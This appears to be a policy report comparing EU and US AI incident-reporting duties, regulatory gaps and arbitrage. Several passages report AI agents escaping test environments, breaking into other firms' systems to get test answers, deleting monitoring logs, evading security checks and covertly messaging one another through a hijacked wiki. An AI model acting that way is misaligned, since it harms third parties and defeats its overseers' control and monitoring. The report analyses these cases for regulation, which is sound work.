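2. **File by the earliest deadline.** A report can state what the company knows and mark the rest as under investigation. The GDPR lets a controller send information in phases, NIS2 has a sequence of reports, and the three states accept amended ones. Redfern can file with all three states by 18 May, twelve days before California's deadline.
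3. **Match the content to the definition.** A data protection authority needs to know how many people the breach affects and what could happen to them. A state agency needs to know why the event is a critical safety incident.

The platform's GDPR notification might begin:

> On 9 May an AI agent that another company was testing copied the records of about 40,000 couriers, one record each. The records include bank details and identity documents, which criminals could use for fraud. We have closed the database to outside connections and are writing to every courier today. Our data protection officer, Elena Riva, can answer questions.

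Redfern's report to New York would describe the same night differently:

> On 9 May an agent running on our model left its test environment, reached the internet and copied data from another company. It also deleted entries from the log we use to monitor it. The test was not designed to provoke deception. We believe this is a critical safety incident because the agent escaped our control and concealed its actions. The incident arose from internal use of the model.

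Redfern's text omits the number of people affected and the risk to them, which the data protection authority needs, and the platform's text omits the only fact that makes the incident reportable in New York.

### Attempts to cut the duplication

Graux and colleagues found the overlap between the AI Act and NIS2 "especially pronounced" in incident reporting. The AI Act already limits some duplicate reporting. If another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires that provider to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act also reduces duplication by having manufacturers file once on a shared platform that reaches both the national CSIRT and ENISA.

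The Commission proposed a broader version in the data half of its November 2025 package. Companies would file through a single EU reporting point run by ENISA, which would send each report to the right authorities. The reporting point would cover the GDPR, NIS2 and rules for banks, digital identity services and critical infrastructure, but not the AI Act. Rijo explains that the proposal would also limit GDPR notifications to breaches likely to pose a high risk and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

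For the platform, this would replace two portals with one. It would also move the GDPR deadline from Friday to Saturday 13 May, while the NIS2 notification would still be due on Friday. The high-risk test would reduce paperwork, but authorities would no longer hear about breaches that firms judged less serious. Redfern would gain nothing, because its reports go to the AI Office and the American states.

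The reporting point is not yet law, because Parliament has not agreed its position on the package. ENISA would have 18 months to build the portal once the law is in force, so the portal would probably not be ready in time for an incident in May 2028.

The United States has tried to align its federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in force across 22 federal agencies, and seven more proposed. It found that they differed on what counts as an incident, when to report it and what to include. The department recommended a model definition, a standard 72-hour deadline and a common form, and suggested that agencies study whether to create a single reporting portal.

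These recommendations did not bind the agencies. A 2022 law had already required the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write an incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure. In April 2024 CISA proposed giving companies 72 hours to report, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The law lets a company skip the CISA report if it has given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. A 2024 Senate bill would have created a committee to harmonise federal cybersecurity rules, but Congress did not pass it.

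## Checking whether a frontier developer can fall between the laws

Redfern had to tell the EU's AI Office when its agent broke into the delivery platform, because the agent ran on a model that the company had released two months earlier. If Redfern had kept the model in-house, it could have argued that the AI Act did not apply. Critics call gaps like this loopholes. Some are deliberate exemptions, some close on a known date, and some are already covered by another law. Five steps help to tell them apart.

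1. Name the conduct. Nobody can check the claim that "developers can avoid the AI Act". Anyone can check the claim that Redfern may test an unreleased model without telling an authority.
2. Find the law whose stated purpose covers the conduct. If there is none, the conduct is simply unregulated.
3. Find the words that let the conduct out, such as an exemption, a definition, a threshold or a date.
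4. Ask whether another law catches it, and whether the same information then reaches the same people. The GDPR may make a hacked firm warn its customers, but it won't tell any authority how an AI agent escaped.
5. Ask where the hole comes from. The division between laws is to blame if a duty disappears between them, as the notice to warehouse staff did when machinery moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Otherwise lawmakers usually considered the conduct and chose to leave it out, and only a change to that law will help.

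| Candidate | What lets it out | What else catches it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The AI Act's research exemption | State incident rules, narrowly | Partly open |
| Use only inside the company | The model never reaches the market | State rules on internal use | Open in the EU, partly closed by the states |
| General-purpose system used for a high-risk decision | No declared high-risk purpose | Another article of the AI Act; sometimes the GDPR | Closed on paper, weak in practice |
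| Older models and systems | Transition rules | The GDPR, for personal data | Temporary for models, lasting for many systems |
| Redaction | Exceptions for secrets and security | The AI Office's unredacted copies | Open for the public |
| Small or adapted models | Computing thresholds | EU rules, for many models below the US threshold | Open for most adapted models |

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

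Two companies' accidents have made this sentence important. The first is the attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI's agents broke in to get the answers to an internal test of hacking skills they were taking.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and found the fourth in August.

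The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting that covered loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

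*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is the wording of the Act. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and that the duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of models on the market. The OpenAI model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Küsters finds no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it never released.

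The weakest of the Commission's three answers is that an agent on the open internet is no longer in a laboratory, so the exception for real-world testing applies. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not meet that definition.

A better argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Arnold and Llerena, some of the agents ran on this model, which they distinguish from the unreleased one. If Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was not work "prior to" release, so the exemption does not cover that part of the test.

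The strongest argument rests on Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists development among the sources of such risks, alongside release and use. A company that already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU could therefore breach Article 55 through careless development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

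Article 55 concerns the risks of the provider's regulated models, so a company can still argue that an unreleased research model is a separate model that the article doesn't cover. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so this argument may fail if the research model shares its pre-training with a product.

Timing also helps the companies. All the incidents they have disclosed in these two cases happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The duties had applied to newer models for a year by then, but the Commission had promised to treat firms that signed the code of practice as acting in good faith during that year, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

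The state laws might have covered what EU law did not, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that they did. Because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage, it could count only as a model deceiving its developer. In July, they thought it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. The Next Web reports that evaluators from METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks, which strengthens the case for deception. But the laws also require an increase in catastrophic risk, which would still be hard to prove.

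A different OpenAI case shows that companies sometimes report anyway. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another there in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report fulfilled. The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and the agents had stolen nothing. Any duty to report also depended on outside researchers, who found the takeover although the law does not require them to look for such incidents.

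The exemption therefore leaves a limited gap. It probably covers the test of a model that the company never releases. It should not cover tests of a model already on sale, or excuse a provider from considering how its own development work could cause harm. It also would not protect a provider that refuses an information request from the Commission or gives misleading answers. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin whom The Next Web quotes, points out that doing so "is finable on its own".

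The gap comes from a choice in the AI Act. Lawmakers wanted to protect research, and a developer can hardly finish documenting a model while still changing it. An accident, however, can be reported during development because it has already happened. Küsters notes that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations, and suggests that the Commission could clarify reporting through guidance or the code.

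### Models used only inside the company

Suppose Redfern trains a stronger model in 2029 and gives it only to its own engineers. The model could still escape or help a careless employee do serious damage. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk address these dangers, among others.

The model falls outside the Act because the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The Commission reads that phrase broadly, to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Redfern must comply if its model screens job applicants in Milan or runs the customer service that Redfern sells there, but not if the model only designs experiments in Oakland.

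Many uses fall between these two. Redfern's engineers might use the model to write most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Italy. Redfern would say the model saves time but is not essential, because people could write the code. The Commission could answer that the company no longer has enough people to do so. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, which have yet to decide what "essential" means.

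The American laws cover more here, because they apply once a company trains a sufficiently large model, whether or not it sells the model. Large developers file summaries of internal risks, which give California, New York and Illinois information about Redfern's internal model that the AI Office has no clear right to demand.

However, some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use, which Arnold and Llerena find confusing. They think the federal government will usually have to deal with threats to national security, and it can't act on a summary that a state agency doesn't share.

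Anthropic has an internal model of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to ship. Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of how dangerous its models are. The *Risk Report* does not show how many such models other developers have.

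Internal use falls outside the EU rules unless it affects outsiders in one of the two ways the Commission has set out. This gap again results from a choice in the Act, whose recitals expressly exempt purely internal processes. The exemption suits a factory that builds a model to schedule its machines better than it suits a frontier developer, whose internal models Arnold and Llerena expect to be more capable than its public ones and to run with fewer safeguards.

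### General-purpose systems with no declared high-risk use

Whether Article 86 applies depends on a system's intended purpose, so it might not cover a system sold for no particular purpose. Redfern sells a general assistant for writing, coding and answering questions, and its terms forbid customers from using it for hiring.

Suppose that in April 2028 the courier applies for a supervisor's job at another warehouse. The manager pastes 40 CVs into the assistant, asks it to rank them, and interviews the top five. The courier ranks 31st and is rejected. The warehouse could argue that it used an ordinary office tool, not a recruitment system.

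Under Article 25 of the AI Act, however, a firm that gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The warehouse would then have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, and the courier could ask for an explanation. The GDPR may also apply to the decision. If the manager never opened the other 35 CVs, the ranking in effect determined who was rejected, and the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case would support treating it as an automated decision.

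These rules work badly for a firm that does not know it has become a provider. The warehouse has no technical file, has not registered the system and has told nobody that it uses it. The courier will not ask for an explanation if she does not know that software ranked her.

Redfern's terms also affect what it must share. Under Article 25, the original provider must give the new one the information it needs, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The warehouse can tell the courier that an assistant ranked her 31st, but it may be unable to say much about how the assistant did so.

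On paper, Article 86 still applies when a general-purpose system makes or supports a high-risk decision, but finding out about the decision is harder. This weakness arises because the AI Act regulates by purpose, which works well for software that a vendor sells for one task. An authority could check for the problem without waiting for a complaint by asking employers which general assistants their managers use.

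### Older models and systems

Until 2 August 2027, a developer can sell a general-purpose model that reached the EU market before August 2025 without publishing a summary of its training content. The GDPR already applies if the developer trained the model on personal data, but it does not require an equivalent summary.

For models, this is a delay with a fixed end, so "loophole" is too strong a word. The delay could extend beyond the models that firms sold in 2025. If the Commission treats versions that share a pre-training run as the same model, a developer could claim the extra time for an updated version too. That reading helps the Commission with unreleased models but would weaken its position here.

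The exemption for systems already in service creates a more lasting problem for high-risk systems, because most of them lose it only if their design changes significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU mainly gained time. This understates the effect on transition rules, because delaying the rules for Annex III systems also moved the cut-off for the exemption. An employer that puts a recruitment tool into service in early 2027 can keep using it without owing an Article 86 explanation, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly. Under the old dates, the employer would have owed one.

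National employment law and the GDPR will still cover some of those decisions. The gap comes from the AI Act's own transition rule, so merging the Act with other laws would not close it.

### What redaction leaves out

In California, a company that removes trade secrets or security details from its framework must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The exceptions serve a sound purpose, because a public account of exactly how a model resists attack would help attackers, and a rival could copy a description of a new training method.

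A reader cannot tell how much a missing passage matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has compared public and private versions of a report at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

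Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. This is better evidence than a general suspicion of secrecy because the reviewers saw the missing material, but it comes from one section of one company's report, and METR describes the review as relatively lightweight.

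Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review and to redact anything in it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. On 15 October 2026, shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

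More access has not meant that the public sees more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

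In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside access brought this disagreement to the public because the reviewers could publish their judgement, even without all the evidence.

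Redaction does not always remove important information. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The AI Office receives unredacted copies, which partly closes this gap for the authorities. Companies that sign the code must send these copies within five business days of confirming a framework, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). Neither the AI Office nor the Illinois auditor can disclose the secrets to the public.

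Redaction therefore leaves a gap in what the public can see, and each law deliberately allows it. Having separate laws makes the problem worse for officials, because California's Office of Emergency Services may have only the redacted framework while the AI Office in Brussels holds the full one. Arnold and Llerena explain that the AI Act permits the Commission to share confidential information with foreign authorities only under a confidentiality agreement.

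A law could require every redacted report to include a statement from someone independent who has read the full version, saying whether the missing parts would change the conclusions. This could reduce the harm from redaction without revealing any secrets. METR already publishes such statements, but only with developers' permission.

### Small models and adapted models

Brenta's model falls outside the American laws but not the EU's rules on systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The AI Act can therefore cover a small but dangerous model that falls outside the three states' laws, provided that its developer sells it in the EU and the Commission notices it.

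The check is harder for adapted models. Companies often fine-tune another firm's model, which means training it further. The Commission normally treats the adapter as a provider only if the further training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, the adapter has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Suppose a company in Verona fine-tunes Brenta's model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a third of Brenta's 4 × 10^25 (about 1.33 × 10^25), so the company is not a provider of a new model, even though its fine-tuning alone used more computing than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 1.4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become a provider.

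Few adapters use nearly that much computing power. The more common danger is that a little fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and the amount of computing power used does not measure that change. Brenta's documents describe the model before the change, and the Verona company does not have to produce any documents on the model.

Other rules still apply to what the company builds. If it sells a chatbot, it must tell people they are talking to a machine, and if it sells a recruitment tool, the high-risk rules will apply. The American position is less certain because the three state laws do not make clear whether a firm that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has "trained" one.

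The Commission chose the one-third rule to spare the many small firms that adapt models from paperwork. That is reasonable for a company that teaches a model plumbing terms. The rule is only a guideline, and the Commission says it must assess each case individually, so it could treat a small but dangerous change differently. Until it does, this gap remains for most adapted models. Firms that choose their computing budget to stay under the limit raise a separate question about avoidance.

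### Does dividing the law help developers escape?

It is plausible to blame fragmentation, because each law has its own trigger and a developer with good lawyers can look for conduct that meets none of them. Information about the same case also ends up in different offices. A state agency may hold a summary of Redfern's internal risks, while the AI Office has the company's full safety framework and a data protection authority knows how many people lost their data. No rule requires anyone to put the three together.

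On the other hand, a developer can fall between the laws only by avoiding all of them, which is harder than avoiding one. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that a single AI decision can breach several laws at once. They count the resulting penalties among the problems of fragmented enforcement, but the overlap also means that a firm exempt under one law is often still exposed under another. The state rules on internal use and the AI Office's unredacted copies are examples.

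Each of the six candidate gaps results mainly from the choice of an exemption, a date or a definition, rather than from lawmakers dividing the subject between several statutes. A single AI law with the same choices would have the same gaps, so the defenders of overlap have the better argument about what causes them.

More laws do not necessarily mean more protection. The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident, so an event that falls outside one law's definition falls outside all three. The state laws do add protection on internal use, because they apply when a developer trains a model, whereas the EU's law applies when the developer sells it. Overlapping laws close a gap only where they have relevant differences, and those differences are also why developers complain about having to comply with all of them.

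## Telling regulatory arbitrage from ordinary compliance

The company in Verona does not have to produce documents on its version of Brenta's model because its fine-tuning used less than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is ordinary compliance if the company never needed more, but regulatory arbitrage if it planned a longer run and shortened it to stay under the limit. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies, without changing what the business does in substance.

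Legal scholars took the idea of regulatory arbitrage from finance. In a 2010 article (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010), the tax scholar Victor Fleischer defined it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats one of his examples, in which a company would be better run if it incorporated in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to pay less tax on the same business.

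Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the term covers and notes that some writers apply it to any legal avoidance. That definition would include a firm that drops a risky product because the rules are strict, even though strict rules are partly meant to have that effect.

Different treatment under two laws isn't suspicious in itself. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) discusses financial instruments that count as debt for tax purposes and as equity for bank regulators, and concludes that this inconsistency is not necessarily a problem. The same is true of a loan refusal that falls under the AI Act but, because a bank employee genuinely reviewed it, not under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

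Arbitrage also differs from a breach because it works only if the facts are as the firm presents them. A vendor that sells a recruitment tool but calls it a calendar app has broken the law.

### Three signs

Suppose the Verona company's engineers planned a run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which would have made the company a provider. After a call with its lawyers, it cut the run to 1.3 × 10^25, just below the limit.

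The cut shows all three signs of arbitrage. It changed the form of the training but hardly the substance, since the two runs would produce nearly the same model. The company cut the run when it learned of the limit. And the benefit depends on the rules being unaligned. If every adapter had to document its changes, the shorter run would save the company only electricity.

The last two signs can mislead on their own. Firms also finish honest compliance work just before a deadline. A firm that withdraws a product from one country would have no reason to do so if every country had the same rules, yet its customers there really lose the product. The first sign therefore matters most, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check because the evidence is in training plans and old product descriptions. It helps to ask whether the people the rule protects would notice any difference.

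The table applies this question to six routes open to AI firms.

| Route | Ordinary choice if | Arbitrage if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a country of establishment | Staff and management move there | Only contracts or a registered office move | One clear case, from before the AI laws |
| Adding a human reviewer | The reviewer has the time, facts and power to overrule the software | The reviewer approves whatever the software proposes | Court and regulatory cases, but no count |
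| Describing a system as outside a high-risk category | The system really does a minor task | The description changes and the use does not | Indirect, from New York; only warnings in the EU |
| Signing part of a voluntary code | The firm meets its other duties in another way | It claims the code's advantages without following it | Lists of signatories |
| Delaying or withholding a product | People in the region go without it | The firm rushes out a first copy to escape later rules | Companies' own statements |
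| Using slow transposition | The firm works under the law in force where it already operates | It shifts work to countries that are late | None yet |

### Moving between countries

Facebook's 2018 change to its terms shows all three signs of regulatory arbitrage. In April, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the company announced that its US headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe, as Pollman recounts. Their service stayed the same, but they lost the protection of European privacy law.

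The case is weak evidence about the AI Act, which binds any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Moving an office can still affect which national authority supervises a company. Pollman also explains why companies don't move more often. A company that moves for one country's privacy rules also gets its taxes, courts and labour market, and it can lose public goodwill if the move looks cynical.

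Slow transposition of the Platform Work Directive gives firms less to exploit than it seems. A Berlin platform that still works under the GDPR alone is not engaging in arbitrage, because the German legislature is responsible for the delay. The platform also cannot put its Bologna couriers under German law, because the directive applies to work performed in the EU wherever the platform is established. It could exploit the delay only by shifting business to countries that are late in transposing the directive. The deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to know whether any platform will do this.

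### Adding a reviewer who reviews nothing

Public evidence on how firms use Article 22 of the GDPR comes mainly from disputes, such as the Uber cases in the Netherlands. Disputes can't show how many firms employ a human reviewer in name only, and a firm whose reviewer looks convincing on paper may never attract a complaint.

A company cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by adding a purely nominal reviewer, because the rules still apply unless the reviewer has real influence on the decision. But it is hard to prove that a reviewer is nominal. A reviewer who confirms 99% of account closures may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be right 99% of the time. An authority could test this by adding some closures it knows to be wrong to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

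### What happened in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output.

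For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

These numbers don't show what share of employers avoided the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about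 shops or warehouses.

The impact ratios in published audits are a better clue. These ratios compare how often a tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most favoured group. US regulators use 0.8 as an informal warning line, and only nine of 386 published ratios were below it. Yet in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study based on 16 interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

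That is a calculated breach, since a poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Arbitrage, in which an employer keeps the tool and merely says the recruiter's judgement carries more weight, would look the same from outside as a truthful claim of exemption. The New York evidence shows how much room the rule leaves for arbitrage, but not how many employers engaged in it.

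New York City was not well placed to tell whether employers were avoiding its AI hiring law or complying with it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

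All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison measures how well the city checked them and doesn't cover employers that published none. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that means little if most complaints never reach it. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody reports.

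The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Providers must register the listed systems they exempt under Article 6(3), so from December 2027 authorities can count these claims and check a sample, but they won't see vendors that deny their tools are on the list.

European evidence on misclassification so far consists of warnings. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. Some of the civil society groups feared that firms would use the Act's exemptions to misclassify systems, particularly in the justice sector. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody could cite an actual case.

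The interviews help distinguish arbitrage from similar responses to regulation. Some companies avoid high-risk systems even when they lose business by doing so, which is a real change of conduct. Others, according to one start-up's head of research, ignored the Act because no authority was there to enforce it, so they were counting on not being caught. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common either response is.

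### Signing some of a code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the full code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta signed none of it, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

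The Act's transparency and copyright rules bind both xAI and Google, but xAI has to show in its own way that it meets them. It also gave up some advantages of signing. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories have, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta later signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content, so it seems to judge each code on its merits or on how burdensome it is.

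Signatories pose the greater risk of arbitrage because they could accept the lighter scrutiny without changing how they work. A list of signatures can't show this, but model providers' answers to the AI Office's first formal information requests might. The Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

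### Keeping a product out of a region

One New York employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in the city. This is compliance, because candidates for those jobs are not subject to the software, even if lawmakers hoped employers would have their tools audited rather than avoid using them.

Companies have made similar decisions about whole products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. A month later Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both companies have an interest in looser rules, so their explanations are poor evidence of what the law required. But neither decision was arbitrage, because neither gave European users the product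 without the protection.

By contrast, a vendor would show all three signs if it rushed to sell one copy of a recruitment tool to a friendly customer just before the high-risk rules start, solely to keep later copies exempt. The rules are still a year away, so vendors have an incentive to do this, but the practice has not yet been observed.

### When firms follow the strictest rule everywhere

Firms sometimes do the opposite of arbitrage and apply the strictest rule to everyone, because one process costs less than several. When the strict rule is European, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Firms are less likely to do this if they can cheaply split their product by region.

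Companies responded to the GDPR in both ways within weeks. Facebook was moving users out of the law's reach while Microsoft said it would extend the law's main individual rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Some employers also complied with New York's law when it may not have required them to. Four with no vacancies in the city at the time had published audits, and another posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

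The cost to AI firms of complying differently in each jurisdiction varies by duty. Redfern can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Italy, and one framework can serve three states. A video generator's hidden mark can likewise satisfy both California and the EU. A letter of reasons is easy to confine to one country, and it also helps the recipient challenge the decision. A delivery platform could use its Bologna letter in every country with almost no extra drafting costs, but it would then have to answer the resulting complaints. Uniform compliance is therefore more likely for documents about a model than for rights that help people challenge a decision. This prediction is based on incentives, and the examples supporting it are individual companies' choices, not a survey.

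### What the duties cost

In interviews by Hacker and colleagues, companies seemed to object more to the overlaps than to the AI Act itself. The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment repeated what German banking rules already required. BMW said that it has to classify the same data twice because the GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. A health-technology founder said that a start-up in a high-risk field must hire a regulatory officer on day one, along with its chief technology officer.

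These descriptions usefully show where the work arises, but they don't measure its cost, since nobody reported audited spending and most of the duties had yet to apply. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of views, not to represent all firms, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the project. The white paper supports the claim that firms experience overlap as a burden, but it can't show how large the burden is or whether it exceeds the benefit to the people the duties protect.

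Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured how widely regulatory topics were spread across US federal agencies, though not for AI. They used software to sort the US government's daily journal from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. A topic's score is one minus the sum of the agencies' squared shares. If one agency does all the work, the score is 0. If two agencies split it equally, the score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

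They then weighted each topic by its share of each company's annual report. A company that devotes 60% of its report to the shared topic and 40% to the single-agency topic scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The final data cover 60,573 company-years.

The study tests whether having several regulators helps a company, which could lobby the friendliest agency or follow the loosest rule, or burdens it with repeated and conflicting demands. The results support the second idea. In the working-paper version, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation was associated with overhead costs, relative to assets, that were 3.8% of a standard deviation higher. Productivity was 3.2% of a standard deviation lower the next year, and return on assets was about 5% of a standard deviation lower. These effects are small for any one company but consistent across the outcomes.

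The harm was weaker where agencies wrote documents together, so the researchers concluded that inconsistency does more harm than repetition. Fragmentation also deterred new companies from entering an industry and pushed small ones out. Graux and colleagues expect a similar pattern in EU digital law, where multinationals can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups.

This evidence applies only indirectly to AI transparency duties. The study covers listed American companies and federal agencies in every industry, whereas an AI firm faces different statutes in different jurisdictions. The score measures how many agencies deal with a topic, not the quality of their rules, and the study doesn't measure what the public gained from the oversight. The study compares each company with itself over time and with others in its industry, which rules out many rival explanations but not all.

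Some firms may gain even if firms lose on average. Fleischer argued that arbitrage shifts regulatory costs onto others, and a company that can pay lawyers to find the lightest rule may do well under the same divided system that drives a smaller rival out of the market. The study still weakens the claim that companies in general profit from having many regulators.

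## Choosing a way to harmonise the duties

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that regulatory fragmentation harmed American companies less where regulators had written documents together. A legislator may therefore be able to cut the cost of overlapping duties without repealing any of them. Six methods are available, and they differ in how much existing law they leave in place.

| Method | What changes | Example |
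|---|---|---|
| One law yields to another | A duty stops applying where another law covers the same ground | AI Act and product safety law |
| Compliance with one law counts for another | Both duties remain, but one piece of work can meet both | Equivalence clauses in three US states |
| Shared form | Firms record the same facts in the same way | Digital Services Act reporting templates |
| Lead authority | One regulator handles a firm on behalf of the others | The GDPR's system for cross-border cases |
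| Common minimum | Every state must reach one level and may go above it | Platform Work Directive |
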